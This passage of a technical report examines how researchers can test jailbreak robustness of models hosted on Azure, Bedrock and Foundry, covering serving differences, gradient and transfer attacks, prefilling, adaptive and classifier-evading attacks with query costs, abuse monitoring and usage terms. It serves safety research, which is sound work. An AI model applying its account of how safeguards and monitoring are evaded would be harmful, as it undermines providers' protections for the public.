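The four-point gap between the first two rows reflects how the cloud serves the model, including the template, the precision, the software, any hidden text and any unannounced check applied to all customers. The fourteen-point gap between the last two rows reflects the guardrail. With a closed model the first row is missing, so the tester can't separate the model's behaviour from the effects of how the cloud serves it. On Azure, a tester who isn't allowed to turn off the harm filters can only approximate the second row by using the loosest permitted setting.

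The tester needs to match the settings in all three runs and repeat each prompt several times. With 100 prompts instead of 1,000, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Artificial Analysis publishes a comparison of this kind for capability. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, the company runs each model's official weights on machines it owns or rents to get a reference score, publishes the software versions and launch settings, and reports each provider's score as a percentage of the reference. The tests cover tool use, hard academic questions and recall from long documents. In its first results, Artificial Analysis (2026) traced much of the providers' shortfall against the reference to how they served the models. Some providers of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning, and the most restrictive scored half the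 reference or less on the academic questions. Some endpoints for gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool use, against 37% for the reference.

A short output limit would also distort a jailbreak test. If the service cuts the model off while it is still reasoning, the tester receives no harmful answer and records a failed attack, even though the model did not refuse.

By November 2026, Azure and Bedrock both scored close to the reference for gpt-oss-120b. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 104% for Bedrock, 97% for Azure and 78% for Google Vertex, in what appears to be the accuracy column. A score above 100% is probably due to chance or a small difference in set-up. These figures make it less likely that serving this model on Azure or Bedrock has a large effect on its behaviour, but a service can match the reference on academic questions and still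 refuse more or less often.

No published study appears to compare jailbreak success on a cloud service with a local run of the same weights. The nearest evidence is a post on Durner's personal blog, *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, which reports that security evaluations of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller gpt-oss model, sometimes differed by ten percentage points or more between two combinations of graphics card and serving software. Neither combination was a commercial cloud service, so the result is not evidence about Azure or Bedrock. But it does show that local runs of the same weights can give different results. A tester whose local run uses different software from the cloud's could therefore mistake an ordinary software difference for a hidden safeguard. Testers could measure how large such differences are by running the local copy with two serving programs before comparing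 it with the cloud.

### Retirement

Anthropic regularly retires older models as it launches new ones, and Claude in Foundry follows the same schedule as Anthropic's API. By November 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were listed in Foundry as deprecated, the stage before retirement. Once Anthropic retires a model everywhere, outsiders can't repeat earlier tests of it or try new attacks on it.

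Anyscale, one of the nine companies in the Llama audit, withdrew its endpoints in August 2024 while Gao and colleagues were still collecting data. They obtained answers from only one Anyscale model, on one set of prompts.

After a provider retires a model, other researchers can still have a new judge score the answers the tester saved, or run the saved text through a current filter. They can't check whether a 5% success rate was due to chance, because that requires new answers from the model. If the model is open-weight, they can generate new answers locally, but the cloud's filter from the day of the test is no longer available.

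Exact replication of system-level results can therefore become impossible long before the model is retired. Anthropic announced a new cyber classifier for Fable 5 three weeks after launch, and customers can no longer send prompts through the original. Anyone who wants another group to confirm such a result needs to arrange it within days of the first run, and both groups need to record the date, the region and the full response to every prompt.

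## Attacks possible with and without the weights

Some well-known jailbreak methods require access to a model's weights, so a test run through a hosted service cannot include them. A model that withstands every attack in such a test may still be vulnerable to those methods.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts test methods by the access they need. Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the tester see the weights and the model's internal activity, and retrain the model. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as a service that also returns token probabilities. The table applies this ordering to Azure and Amazon Bedrock. It also covers control over the start of the answer and over sampling, which both matter for jailbreaks.

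| What the attack needs | Downloaded weights | OpenAI reasoning models on Azure | Claude Fable 5.2 on Bedrock or Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Yes | No | No |
| Internal activations | Yes | No | No |
| Retraining | Yes | Only if Microsoft sells fine-tuning for the model | Only if the platform sells fine-tuning for the model |
| Token probabilities | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
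| Control of the start of the answer | Yes | No such setting in Microsoft's examples | No, the request fails |
| Control of sampling | Yes | Probably not | Almost none |
| Text alone | Yes, with no filter | Yes, through Microsoft's filters | Yes, through Anthropic's classifiers |

### What each kind of access adds

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it turns a prompt into an answer. A tester who has the weights can read and change activations directly, and Casper and colleagues argue that some failures are easier to find this way than by varying the prompt. A hosted API returns no activations. The closest substitute is a summary of the model's reasoning, which Microsoft offers for OpenAI's reasoning models on Azure. Microsoft warns that it may slow or suspend the access of customers who try to extract the raw reasoning by other means.

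Retraining is the most powerful option for anyone who has the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, several studies found that further training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety training. A company can also sell retraining without releasing the weights, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5. A platform may offer this for some models and not others, so the tester has to check. Results from a retrained model shouldn't appear under the original's name, because retraining produces a new model.

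Token probabilities show an attacker whether a failed attempt came close. Two refusals can read the same even if the model was 99% likely to refuse one prompt and 60% likely to refuse the other. In May 2026, Microsoft's general reference for Azure still listed a setting that returns log probabilities and another, logit_bias, that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. But Microsoft's July 2025 guide to reasoning models listed both as unsupported, along with temperature. This restriction probably applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, which Microsoft's *gpt 5.6 sol* describes as the flagship reasoning model of its family. Some newer models may accept these settings when the customer turns reasoning off, and a single trial request will show whether a deployment accepts them. The 2025 survey by Cai and colleagues found that Claude's interfaces returned no log probabilities.

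In prefilling, a tester writes the first words of the model's answer and has the model continue from there. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) lists it among the techniques that can get past safety training, which the paper describes as quite shallow. Anyone running a model locally can prefill an answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists both prefilling and forcing the model to call a tool as errors with HTTP status 400.

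Requests to Fable 5.2 also fail by default if a tester rewrites an earlier turn and then sends back the model's reasoning from later turns. Laboratories that reuse attack scripts written for older Claude models may therefore get many 400 errors. These are better reported as attacks that the interface did not allow, because counting them as failed jailbreaks would make the model look more resistant than the test showed.

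A tester who controls sampling can search for settings at which a model refuses less often. For Fable 5 on Bedrock, AWS accepts only a temperature of 1.0 and a top_p (a cut-off for unlikely tokens) of at least 0.99 but below 1. Anthropic tells customers to leave out all these settings for Fable 5.2. Testers therefore can't set the temperature to zero to make results more repeatable, or use the border-input method of detecting model changes. Microsoft (2025) warned that Azure's model router, a service that picks a model for each request, may ignore the temperature when it picks a reasoning model, so testers could unknowingly report a temperature of 0 that never took effect.

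### How gradient-based search uses the weights

A gradient-based attack treats the search for a jailbreak as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses an answer y that would count as compliance, and a program looks for a prompt x that makes the answer more likely. It measures progress with a loss:

Loss(x) = −log P(y | x)

P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives y in reply to x. The loss is −ln P(y | x), so it falls from 6.9 to 2.3 if the probability rises from 0.1% to 10%. The program can calculate P exactly because it has the weights.

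An attacker with the weights can also compute the gradient, which estimates how the loss would respond to a small change in each part of the prompt. One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every position at once. Without the gradient, the attacker would have to test changes one by one.

The method works less smoothly on text than on images because a program can't change a word slightly, as it can the brightness of a pixel. The gradient only suggests which replacements are worth trying, and the program then has to test them on the model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that GCG, a well-known attack of this kind, takes 500 steps with 512 trials in each, or 256,000 trials, to produce a string of only 20 tokens. They consider current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that search over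 text directly.

### Attacks transferred from an open model

A tester can use an open-weight model's gradients to develop an attack, then try the attack on a closed, hosted model. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

However, transfer is unreliable. *TAO-Attack* (2026) optimised a single suffix (text added to the end of a request) on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, then tried it on four closed models. The suffix succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its success rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. All four models are now old, so the figures don't show how well such a suffix would work on current ones.

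The choice of open model also affects how well a suffix transfers to another model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes developed on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen, which had less safety training, than suffixes developed on Qwen did on Llama. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on other requests.

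Angell and colleagues studied what predicts whether a jailbreak that works on one model will transfer to another. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open-weight models, collecting ten answers to each. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it was strong on the first model and if the two models represented harmless prompts in similar ways. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models. When the researchers made one model more like another, attacks developed on the modified model transferred better.

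The similarity measure uses activations, which a customer of a closed model can't see. If a transferred attack fails, the tester therefore can't tell whether the closed model is robust or the open model was too different from it. On a hosted service, a filter may also have blocked the prompt before it reached the model.

A transferred attack that works proves that the closed service has a weakness, provided the judge was right about the answer. One that fails proves very little. If A is the set of all prompts an attacker could send, T is the smaller set developed on open models, and S(a) is the success rate of prompt a on the closed model, then:

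max S(a) over T ≤ max S(a) over A

The success rate of the best transferred attack is therefore a lower bound on how vulnerable the closed model is. If a laboratory transfers 50 attacks and the best succeeds 4% of the time, the best possible attack succeeds at least 4% of the time, but the experiment gives no upper limit. An attacker who stole the weights could run the gradient search on the closed model itself and might do far better.

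### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. Their central argument is that a tester can show that a failure exists by finding a prompt that causes it, but no finite number of prompts can show that a failure doesn't exist. An auditor with the weights can look for other evidence. For example, to find out whether a model panders to users' politics, the auditor could check whether its activations reveal which side a user is on. If they don't, the model probably isn't pandering, and no set of sample conversations could show this as convincingly.

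They also argue that testing with the weights finds different failures from testing without them. Black-box methods tend to produce attacks in ordinary language, while gradient-based search is good at finding strings that look like gibberish, which a person would be unlikely to think of. Retraining can bring out dangerous knowledge that a model normally withholds, which matters if the weights might leak.

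They also object that black-box testers can't study a system's input and output filters separately from the model. This applies less to Azure and Bedrock than to a chat website, because the two platforms can report what their filters found. It still applies to Fable, because customers can't switch off Anthropic's classifiers.

The paper proposes ways to audit a model without its developer publishing the weights. Auditors could work at the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, or run white-box methods through an interface that never releases the weights. Azure and Bedrock customers have neither option for a closed model.

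*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, because auditors can query the actual system, the results reflect how it behaves in practice, and the risks are smaller than with deeper access. The paper leaves open when an audit needs deeper access. Its point about realism is strong for hosted tests, though a result applies only to the model and filters running at the time. Most outsiders who might misuse a closed model also have only text access, so testers limited to text have the same tools, though not necessarily the same time or skill.

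Recent results also show that text-only attacks can be very strong. Casper and colleagues conceded in 2024 that some black-box methods are competitive for attacking language models, and that attacks written or guided by people are among the best. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, later tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

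| Defence | Earlier or fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, which marks trusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95%, by text search |
| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request | As low as 1% | Above 95%, by text search |
| RPO, which adds an optimised protective prompt | Not given here | 98% by reinforcement learning, 96% by gradients |

Against RPO, an attack that learned from the model's responses did slightly better than one that used gradients. In an online competition, more than 500 people succeeded in every scenario they attempted, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. A laboratory that sends a published list of jailbreaks to Azure once is also using fixed attacks, and these results suggest that a low success rate on such a test is weak evidence that the model is safe.

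The 12 defences were mostly research proposals, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to Microsoft's or Amazon's filters. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated, text-only attack on commercial classifiers. On accounts exempt from bans, it succeeded against Anthropic's biology classifiers with 660,000 queries costing $330, and against GPT-5's input classifier with 800,000 queries costing $210. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the attack evaded the classifier on 23 to 25 of 25 harmful biology prompts (92% to 100%), depending on which of three Claude models was behind it, and reduced the model's capability by less than 5%. The three models were Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the figures don't describe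 the Fable line.

These results weaken the claim that serious testing needs white-box attacks, since text access alone was enough to find serious failures. A laboratory that searches hard enough can use text access to find out whether a customer can get harmful help, but it still can't show that a model is free of a given weakness.

### Request limits, prices and billed refusals

How fast an ordinary customer can search for attacks depends on the account's rate limit for each model. Requests above the limit return an error, which Anthropic lists as status 429 for Foundry. Anthropic suggests that customers ask for a higher limit through Azure. Claude in Foundry has no batch interface for large jobs, and its responses omit the headers that normally show how much of the limit remains. A script should wait and retry after a 429 error, because the prompt never reached the model.

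Anthropic counts every refused request against the limit, on every platform, and charges for some of them. It charges for a refusal that arrives before any output if the category is bio, frontier_llm or reasoning_extraction, but not if it is cyber, general_harms or unnamed. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It applies the charge only in categories where it measures few false alarms, and may change the list. When a classifier stops an answer midway, the customer pays for the prompt and the text already sent. AWS's June 2026 page for Fable 5 described all refusals before output as free, so a budget based on it would be too low for a biology study.

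Anthropic's list price for Fable 5.2 is $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The table assumes 500-token prompts, 1,500-token answers and an invented limit of 60 requests a minute. The larger number of attempts is the number of trials in one GCG search.

| | 10,000 attempts | 256,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if classifiers refuse all, category cyber | $0 | $0 |
| Cost if classifiers refuse all, category bio | $40 | About $1,000 |
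| Cost if the model answers all | $640 | About $16,400 |
| Time needed | 2.8 hours | 3 days |

Billing for refusals would add little to the cost of a small biology study, and even a very large search would cost less than many laboratories spend on equipment. Answers cost far more than refusals because they are longer and output tokens are expensive. A group with an ordinary account is probably limited less by cost than by the provider's response to thousands of flagged prompts, which can include suspending the account.

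### How repeated attempts add up

An attack that rarely works can still succeed if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. If p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, after ten attempts and about 63% after a hundred. A laboratory that tries such an attack ten times will therefore usually find nothing, even though an attacker who tries it a hundred times will probably succeed.

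If k attempts all fail, the tester can use the same formula to calculate the highest value of p that would still produce that result at least 5% of the time. For large k, this is roughly 3/k.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if p = 1% | Highest p consistent with no success (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |

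Ten failures are thus compatible with an attack that works one time in four.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is often false in hosted tests. Resending a prompt adds little if a classifier has already blocked it or the model runs at temperature zero. Success rates also differ between prompts. If one harmful request in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%. A hundred attempts at one randomly chosen request then have a 1% chance of succeeding, rather than the 63% calculated by assuming independence.

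An adaptive attacker uses what earlier attempts revealed, so p rises during the search and the formula gives too low a figure. Suspension can suddenly reduce p to zero, and an unannounced change to the model or filter can raise or lower it.

Testers can report both the average and the highest score across repeated answers to show how much an attack depends on luck. Angell and colleagues did this with ten answers per prompt, which their judge scored from 0 (harmless or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). If nine answers score 0 and one scores 0.9, the average is 0.09 and the highest is 0.9. A user who sends that prompt once will probably get no harmful help, but an attacker who keeps trying will.

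The number of attempts per request matters as much as the total. Suppose a laboratory tries 50 harmful requests 20 times each and gets no harmful help. If the attempts were independent, the 1,000 failures would imply an average success rate of at most about 0.3% across those requests. But the 20 failures on any one request alone are compatible with a success rate of up to 14%, and an attacker may care about only one request.

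Casper and colleagues argue that readers need to know an auditor's access and methods to interpret the result. A paper should therefore never report "no jailbreak found" on its own. The laboratory in this example could write that it found no jailbreak in 1,000 text-only attempts on Fable 5.2 through Bedrock, with 20 fixed prompts for each of 50 requests, no guardrail, default sampling and no adaptive search.

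## Account monitoring and permission to test

A laboratory that sends thousands of harmful prompts can lose its account even if filters block none of them, because abuse monitoring checks for patterns across everything a customer sends, while filters mostly check one request at a time. The prompts alone rarely show whether the sender is a researcher or an attacker, so a tester needs to know who may read the traffic, what the rules allow and whom to ask for permission.

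### Abuse monitoring on Azure

Microsoft monitors the models it sells directly, which include OpenAI's. It described four stages of this monitoring in July 2025 and gave nearly the same description in April 2026.

1. Classifiers look for harmful text in prompts and answers and rate its severity.
2. Algorithms score the customer's pattern of use. The score depends on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Microsoft gives recurring jailbreak attempts as an example of conduct likely to score high.
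3. Microsoft may sample flagged prompts and answers for review. An AI model normally does the review, and authorised employees step in if the model isn't confident enough or isn't available.
4. If the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or end access if the customer doesn't, or if the abuse is severe or recurring.

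A jailbreak study closely matches this description of abuse. A laboratory that words each of 200 harmful requests in 20 ways deliberately sends 4,000 prompts, most of them harmful. It may first get to explain the study when it replies to Microsoft's email, and Microsoft doesn't promise that chance in severe or recurring cases. The email address on the account should therefore reach someone who knows about the study.

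The AI review doesn't store prompts or answers, but Microsoft stores them for human review, in the same geography as the customer's Azure resource. Microsoft says reviewers use secured workstations to look up individual requests after a manager approves. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there. These details matter to a laboratory whose test prompts include real conversations, for example from people in a mental-health crisis.

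Microsoft lets some customers turn off the storage and the human review, which it calls modified abuse monitoring. As of June 2026, Microsoft limited this to customers who could also apply to turn off the harm filters, but each approval needed a separate form. Some advanced models have stricter criteria. Approved customers can confirm that storage is off in the Azure portal, where the resource's ContentLogging property is set to "false". If the property is missing, storage is still on.

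Approval for modified monitoring does not give a customer permission to jailbreak a model. Automated review may continue, and if an account appears to be committing severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can still restrict it or ask the customer to turn human review back on. Microsoft also warns that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers. The approval keeps a laboratory's prompts private, but it also removes the reviewer who might have recognised them as research.

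Preview features need a separate check because, under its preview terms, Microsoft may store content from generative AI features, and its employees may review flagged data unless the feature's own documentation or terms provide otherwise. Microsoft's monitoring doesn't cover Claude in Foundry, where Anthropic reviews flagged traffic.

### Retention and review on Bedrock

In documentation from April 2026 that was still in place on 3 June, AWS called Bedrock's abuse detection "fully automated" and ruled out any human access to inputs or outputs. On 9 June, AWS launched Fable 5 and said in its announcement that Anthropic required 30 days of retention and human review.

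By 4 November 2026, AWS had different rules for different models:

| Model on Bedrock | What AWS keeps for abuse detection | Who may review it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed models | Traffic that classifiers flag, for up to 30 days | Automated systems |
| gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard (open weights) | Nothing under this rule | Nobody |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Automated systems, and AWS employees for flagged traffic |
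| Claude models older than Fable 5 | Nothing under this rule | Nobody |

Images that appear to show child sexual abuse are an exception for every model, because AWS may store and review them.

AWS has been inconsistent about how much Fable traffic a person may read. In October it wrote that it might review the data from any request, but in November it limited human review to flagged traffic. A laboratory should still assume that an AWS employee could read any prompt it sends to Fable. The November list doesn't include Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month, so testers of that model should look up its allowed retention modes through the bedrock-mantle endpoint.

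To call Fable 5 or 5.1, a customer must set the retention mode to `aws_review`. If the mode is lower, the bedrock-runtime endpoint returns a ValidationException. Bedrock can return the same type of error for an illegal image, so a script that checks only the error type could record a wrong account setting as a blocked prompt.

The setting usually covers a whole account in one AWS Region. *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), which reports a September test by the AWS reseller Classmethod, shows how easily a researcher can change it for everyone on the account. The test command named no model, and it switched the account from June's data-sharing mode to AWS review. Classmethod warned that prompts sent from the account would then be subject to retention and review. AWS's own rule is narrower, since a model that permits zero retention, such as Claude Opus 4.8, retains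 nothing regardless of the account's mode.

AWS keeps retained text in the Region that processes the request, which can also be a problem. Classmethod found that Fable 5.1 had no single-Region endpoint, only profiles that spread requests over a larger area or the whole world. A European laboratory that uses the global profile may therefore have its harmful prompts stored outside Europe for a month.

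Some customers can avoid retention. For OpenAI's closed models, they apply through their AWS account team. For Claude, Anthropic decides who is eligible. Customers who qualify for the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards scheme have zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until 31 December 2026, after which the 30-day rule applies to them. AWS plans to let them keep the retained data in their own storage, encrypted with their own keys.

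If AWS detects a possible breach of the rules, it may email the account's contact address to ask how the customer is using Bedrock. AWS can suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer doesn't reply or doesn't comply. At a university, the contact address may belong to a central IT office that doesn't know about the study.

### The providers' reasons and the objections

A classifier that stops 99% of harmful prompts still lets through ten of every thousand. The 990 blocked attempts are an obvious sign that someone is looking for a way in, and a provider that keeps records can act on them. Monitoring can also find attacks that the classifiers missed. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said the 30-day rule was meant to catch new attacks and jailbreaks that get past its classifiers. Anthropic lists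 this later review as one layer of protection, alongside the classifiers, the model's safety training and controls on who gets access.

The objections in June were mostly about privacy. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, argued that Bedrock's whole value was in being a neutral place between customers and developers. A German practitioner called the change a deal breaker, and a healthcare customer asked whether it would need a new contract with Anthropic before sending patient data. Farris also complained that AWS had publicised the data-sharing feature but not the control that lets an organisation block it.

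AWS has since addressed the main complaint by doing the review itself and not sharing the text with Anthropic. A hospital may still object to AWS employees reading its prompts. For safety researchers, whether the reviewer will recognise a test matters more, and neither AWS nor Microsoft publicly documents a way to register one in advance.

Account monitoring is one of the defenses an attacker faces. Davies and colleagues ran their automated attack from accounts exempt from bans, so their result doesn't show that an ordinary customer could finish such an attack before being banned.

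A suspension can also distort a study's results. If a laboratory sorts 1,000 prompts from the mildest category of harm to the most severe and loses its account after sending 600, it has no data on the most severe categories, and its attack success rate describes only the milder ones. Shuffling the prompts would have made the first 600 a fair sample of the whole set, although severe prompts near the start might have brought the suspension sooner. The number of prompts sent before a warning or suspension is worth publishing because it is one of the few measurements of the monitoring that outsiders can make.

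### The rules a tester accepts

A tester on Azure or Bedrock must follow the platform's terms, its rules on security testing, and usually the model developer's usage policy. These rules come from different departments and companies, and they differ on jailbreaks.

| Rules | What they cover | Position on deliberate attempts to get harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's code of conduct (April 2025) | Microsoft's AI services, including OpenAI models on Azure | Prohibits harmful content, with an exception for evaluation and testing |
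| Microsoft's penetration-testing rules | Microsoft's cloud | Set the limits of that exception |
| AWS's Responsible AI Policy (January 2025) | AI services on AWS, including other developers' models | Prohibits intentional circumvention of safety filters, with no exception for testing |
| AWS's penetration-testing rules | The customer's own AWS resources | Allow tests of those resources, but not of AWS's services |
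| Anthropic's terms and usage policy | Claude | Allow some authorised security research |

Microsoft is the most accommodating of safety testing. Its code of conduct bans many kinds of content, including sexually explicit text, instructions for self-harm and support for malware campaigns. But a "limited exception" lets customers generate such content to evaluate and improve their own safety systems, and to test Microsoft's generative AI services as far as its penetration-testing rules permit. Microsoft also tells customers to run their own safety evaluations on every model, whoever sells it, and offers tools that measure vulnerability to jailbreaks.

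The exception lets customers use the harmful content only for internal evaluation and reporting. An attack success rate is a statistic and is probably safe to publish. Printing harmful answers in a paper, or sending them to another university for replication, is much harder to describe as internal use. A laboratory that plans to share its transcripts should first get Microsoft's written agreement.

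Microsoft wrote its testing rules mainly for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with permission to find its weaknesses. Customers can test their own Azure-hosted services without prior approval. Microsoft encourages researchers to create test accounts, and forbids them to overload a service, test other customers' systems, or go further after breaking in. Under that last rule, if an AI agent escapes its test environment and reaches Microsoft's internal network, the experiment has to end there.

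Jailbreak testing on Bedrock appears to break the platform's rules. AWS prohibits customers from using its AI services "to intentionally circumvent safety filters and functionality", or from prompting models to act in ways that violate its policies. Taken literally, the ban covers much ordinary research, including using jailbreaks to test a guardrail the customer configured. AWS probably tolerates such tests, since it sells a detector for prompt attacks and is unlikely to expect customers to deploy it untested. But a laboratory that relies on this tolerance would have little contractual basis for objecting if AWS suspended its account.

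AWS's rules on penetration testing leave it unclear whether customers may test a Bedrock chatbot with jailbreak prompts. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* allows customers to test their own infrastructure without approval for listed services. However, a 2024 answer on AWS re:Post quotes AWS guidance that customers may not assess the security of the AWS services themselves. A jailbreak prompt may test both the chatbot, which is the customer's own resource, and Bedrock's abuse detection, which belongs to AWS.

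The model developer's terms also apply. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces Anthropic's terms, which make Anthropic the seller of Claude even on Bedrock. Customers must follow Anthropic's usage policy and answer reasonable requests to verify who they are and what they are doing. They may not use Claude to train competing models, a restriction that could apply to a laboratory that fine-tunes an open-weight model on Claude's answers. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer is breaking these rules or that the service is at risk or under attack. It promises only to make reasonable efforts to give written notice.

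Anthropic's current usage policy permits security research on systems that the researcher owns, has the owner's authorisation to test, or may test under an authorised bug bounty. A university can therefore ask Claude to look for flaws in its own web server, although a classifier may still block the request. Claude's safeguards belong to Anthropic, so testing them seems to require Anthropic's permission. The company's September 2025 policy explicitly barred users without prior authorisation from jailbreaking its products to get harmful output.

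Suppose a doctoral student wants to send the same 500 jailbreak prompts to an OpenAI model on Azure and to Claude on Bedrock. On Azure, the student can rely on Microsoft's exception, which limits sharing of the answers. On Bedrock, the student needs to check with both AWS and Anthropic that the test is allowed. AWS tells public-sector customers that some developers' restrictions are absolute and that others have an approval or exception process. A researcher could ask about that process too. The safest course is to describe the study to Microsoft, AWS and Anthropic before it starts, including the accounts, dates and number of prompts, and to keep their replies.

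### Suspensions and legal exposure

The best-documented suspension of an outside tester happened on the image generator Midjourney, not on Azure or Bedrock. In January 2024, *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, by the scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen, reported that Midjourney would reproduce scenes from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen after he published his first results, and again after he opened a new account to continue testing.

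Ars Technica reported in September 2024 that OpenAI had emailed users who probed the hidden reasoning of its o1 models and warned that they could lose access. One of them was Marco Figueroa, who ran a bug bounty for AI systems at Mozilla and said the warning hindered his safety work.

Public cases don't reliably show how often this happens, because researchers who lose an account may not want to publicise it, and those who avoid a topic for fear of losing one leave no record.

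Legal action against a researcher is a more remote risk. Microsoft did sue over unauthorised access to Azure OpenAI, in a US federal court in Virginia in December 2024, but it alleged that a group had used stolen customer credentials to reach the service, got around its safeguards and sold the access to others, who made harmful images. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said the images included sexual images of celebrities.

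A researcher who pays for an account and sells nothing is in a very different position from the defendants in Microsoft's case. The case still matters to researchers because two of the laws Microsoft used do not apply only to thieves. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software, and lawyers disagree about whether a cleverly worded prompt could ever count as circumvention.

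Researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 to study bias, harmful output and other questions of AI trustworthiness. The US Copyright Office, which reviews exemptions every three years, recommended against it in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office accepted that the research was important but concluded that obstacles such as suspended accounts came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

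The decision didn't make AI safety research illegal. An older exemption for good-faith security research still exists, and since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring computer-fraud charges over such research. Both cover research on security flaws, so they fit a study of data theft better than a study of racist answers. The department's policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers.

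Contracts also create a smaller legal risk that researchers may not notice. Under the Bedrock terms, the customer must defend Anthropic if a third party sues over the customer's use of Claude in breach of the usage policy. Such a claim seems unlikely if a test's outputs never leave the laboratory, but more plausible if a test agent sends a phishing email to a real person.

### Safe harbours and bounties

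A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow stated rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI developers for a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow accepted practices for disclosing flaws. The technical safe harbour would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. A company could have universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

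The second promise is more useful to someone testing through Azure or Bedrock, where losing the account is much more likely than a lawsuit. It is also harder to keep, because several companies would have to take part. If Anthropic approved a study of Claude but AWS's classifiers flagged the traffic, AWS could still suspend the account. For a safe harbour to work on Bedrock, both companies would have to recognise the same list of researchers.

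Criminals will claim to be researchers to get permission to test. Advance approval addresses this problem but shuts out people without a university affiliation or a reputation. Anyone can appeal a suspension, but researchers may lose weeks of work while they wait. Providers could combine the two arrangements by approving accounts in advance for large studies and offering appeals to everyone else.

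Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They called for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security and protect the people who report, and a shared channel that sends each report to every company affected. A shared channel suits cloud testing particularly well because a jailbreak that works on Claude through Bedrock may also work through Foundry and Anthropic's own API, so three companies might need to act.

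Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, give a narrower form of permission. After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a website that manages such schemes, for reporting potential cyber jailbreaks of the model. Anthropic promised to review submissions and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

The scope leaves out much of what safety researchers study. The cyber classifiers don't cover fraud without a cyber element, and Anthropic doesn't regard a leaked system prompt as a cyber risk. Someone who gets Fable 5 to encourage self-harm would need another channel to report it. AWS also has a disclosure programme on HackerOne for vulnerabilities in its cloud services and open-source projects.

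Some bounties require participants to keep their findings confidential. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for biology jailbreaks offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got its model to answer a set of ten dangerous questions. OpenAI chose the participants from applicants and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements covering their prompts and results. This is a reasonable precaution for instructions that might help someone make a weapon, but it also means that the public may never learn how many people tried or how close they came to succeeding.

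### Access with the safeguards removed

A few organisations can test a closed model without the developer's classifiers. The clearest case is Mythos 5, which AWS (2026) called the same model as Fable 5 "without those safety classifiers". Anthropic more cautiously described it as having fewer safeguards. The model itself may still decline a request.

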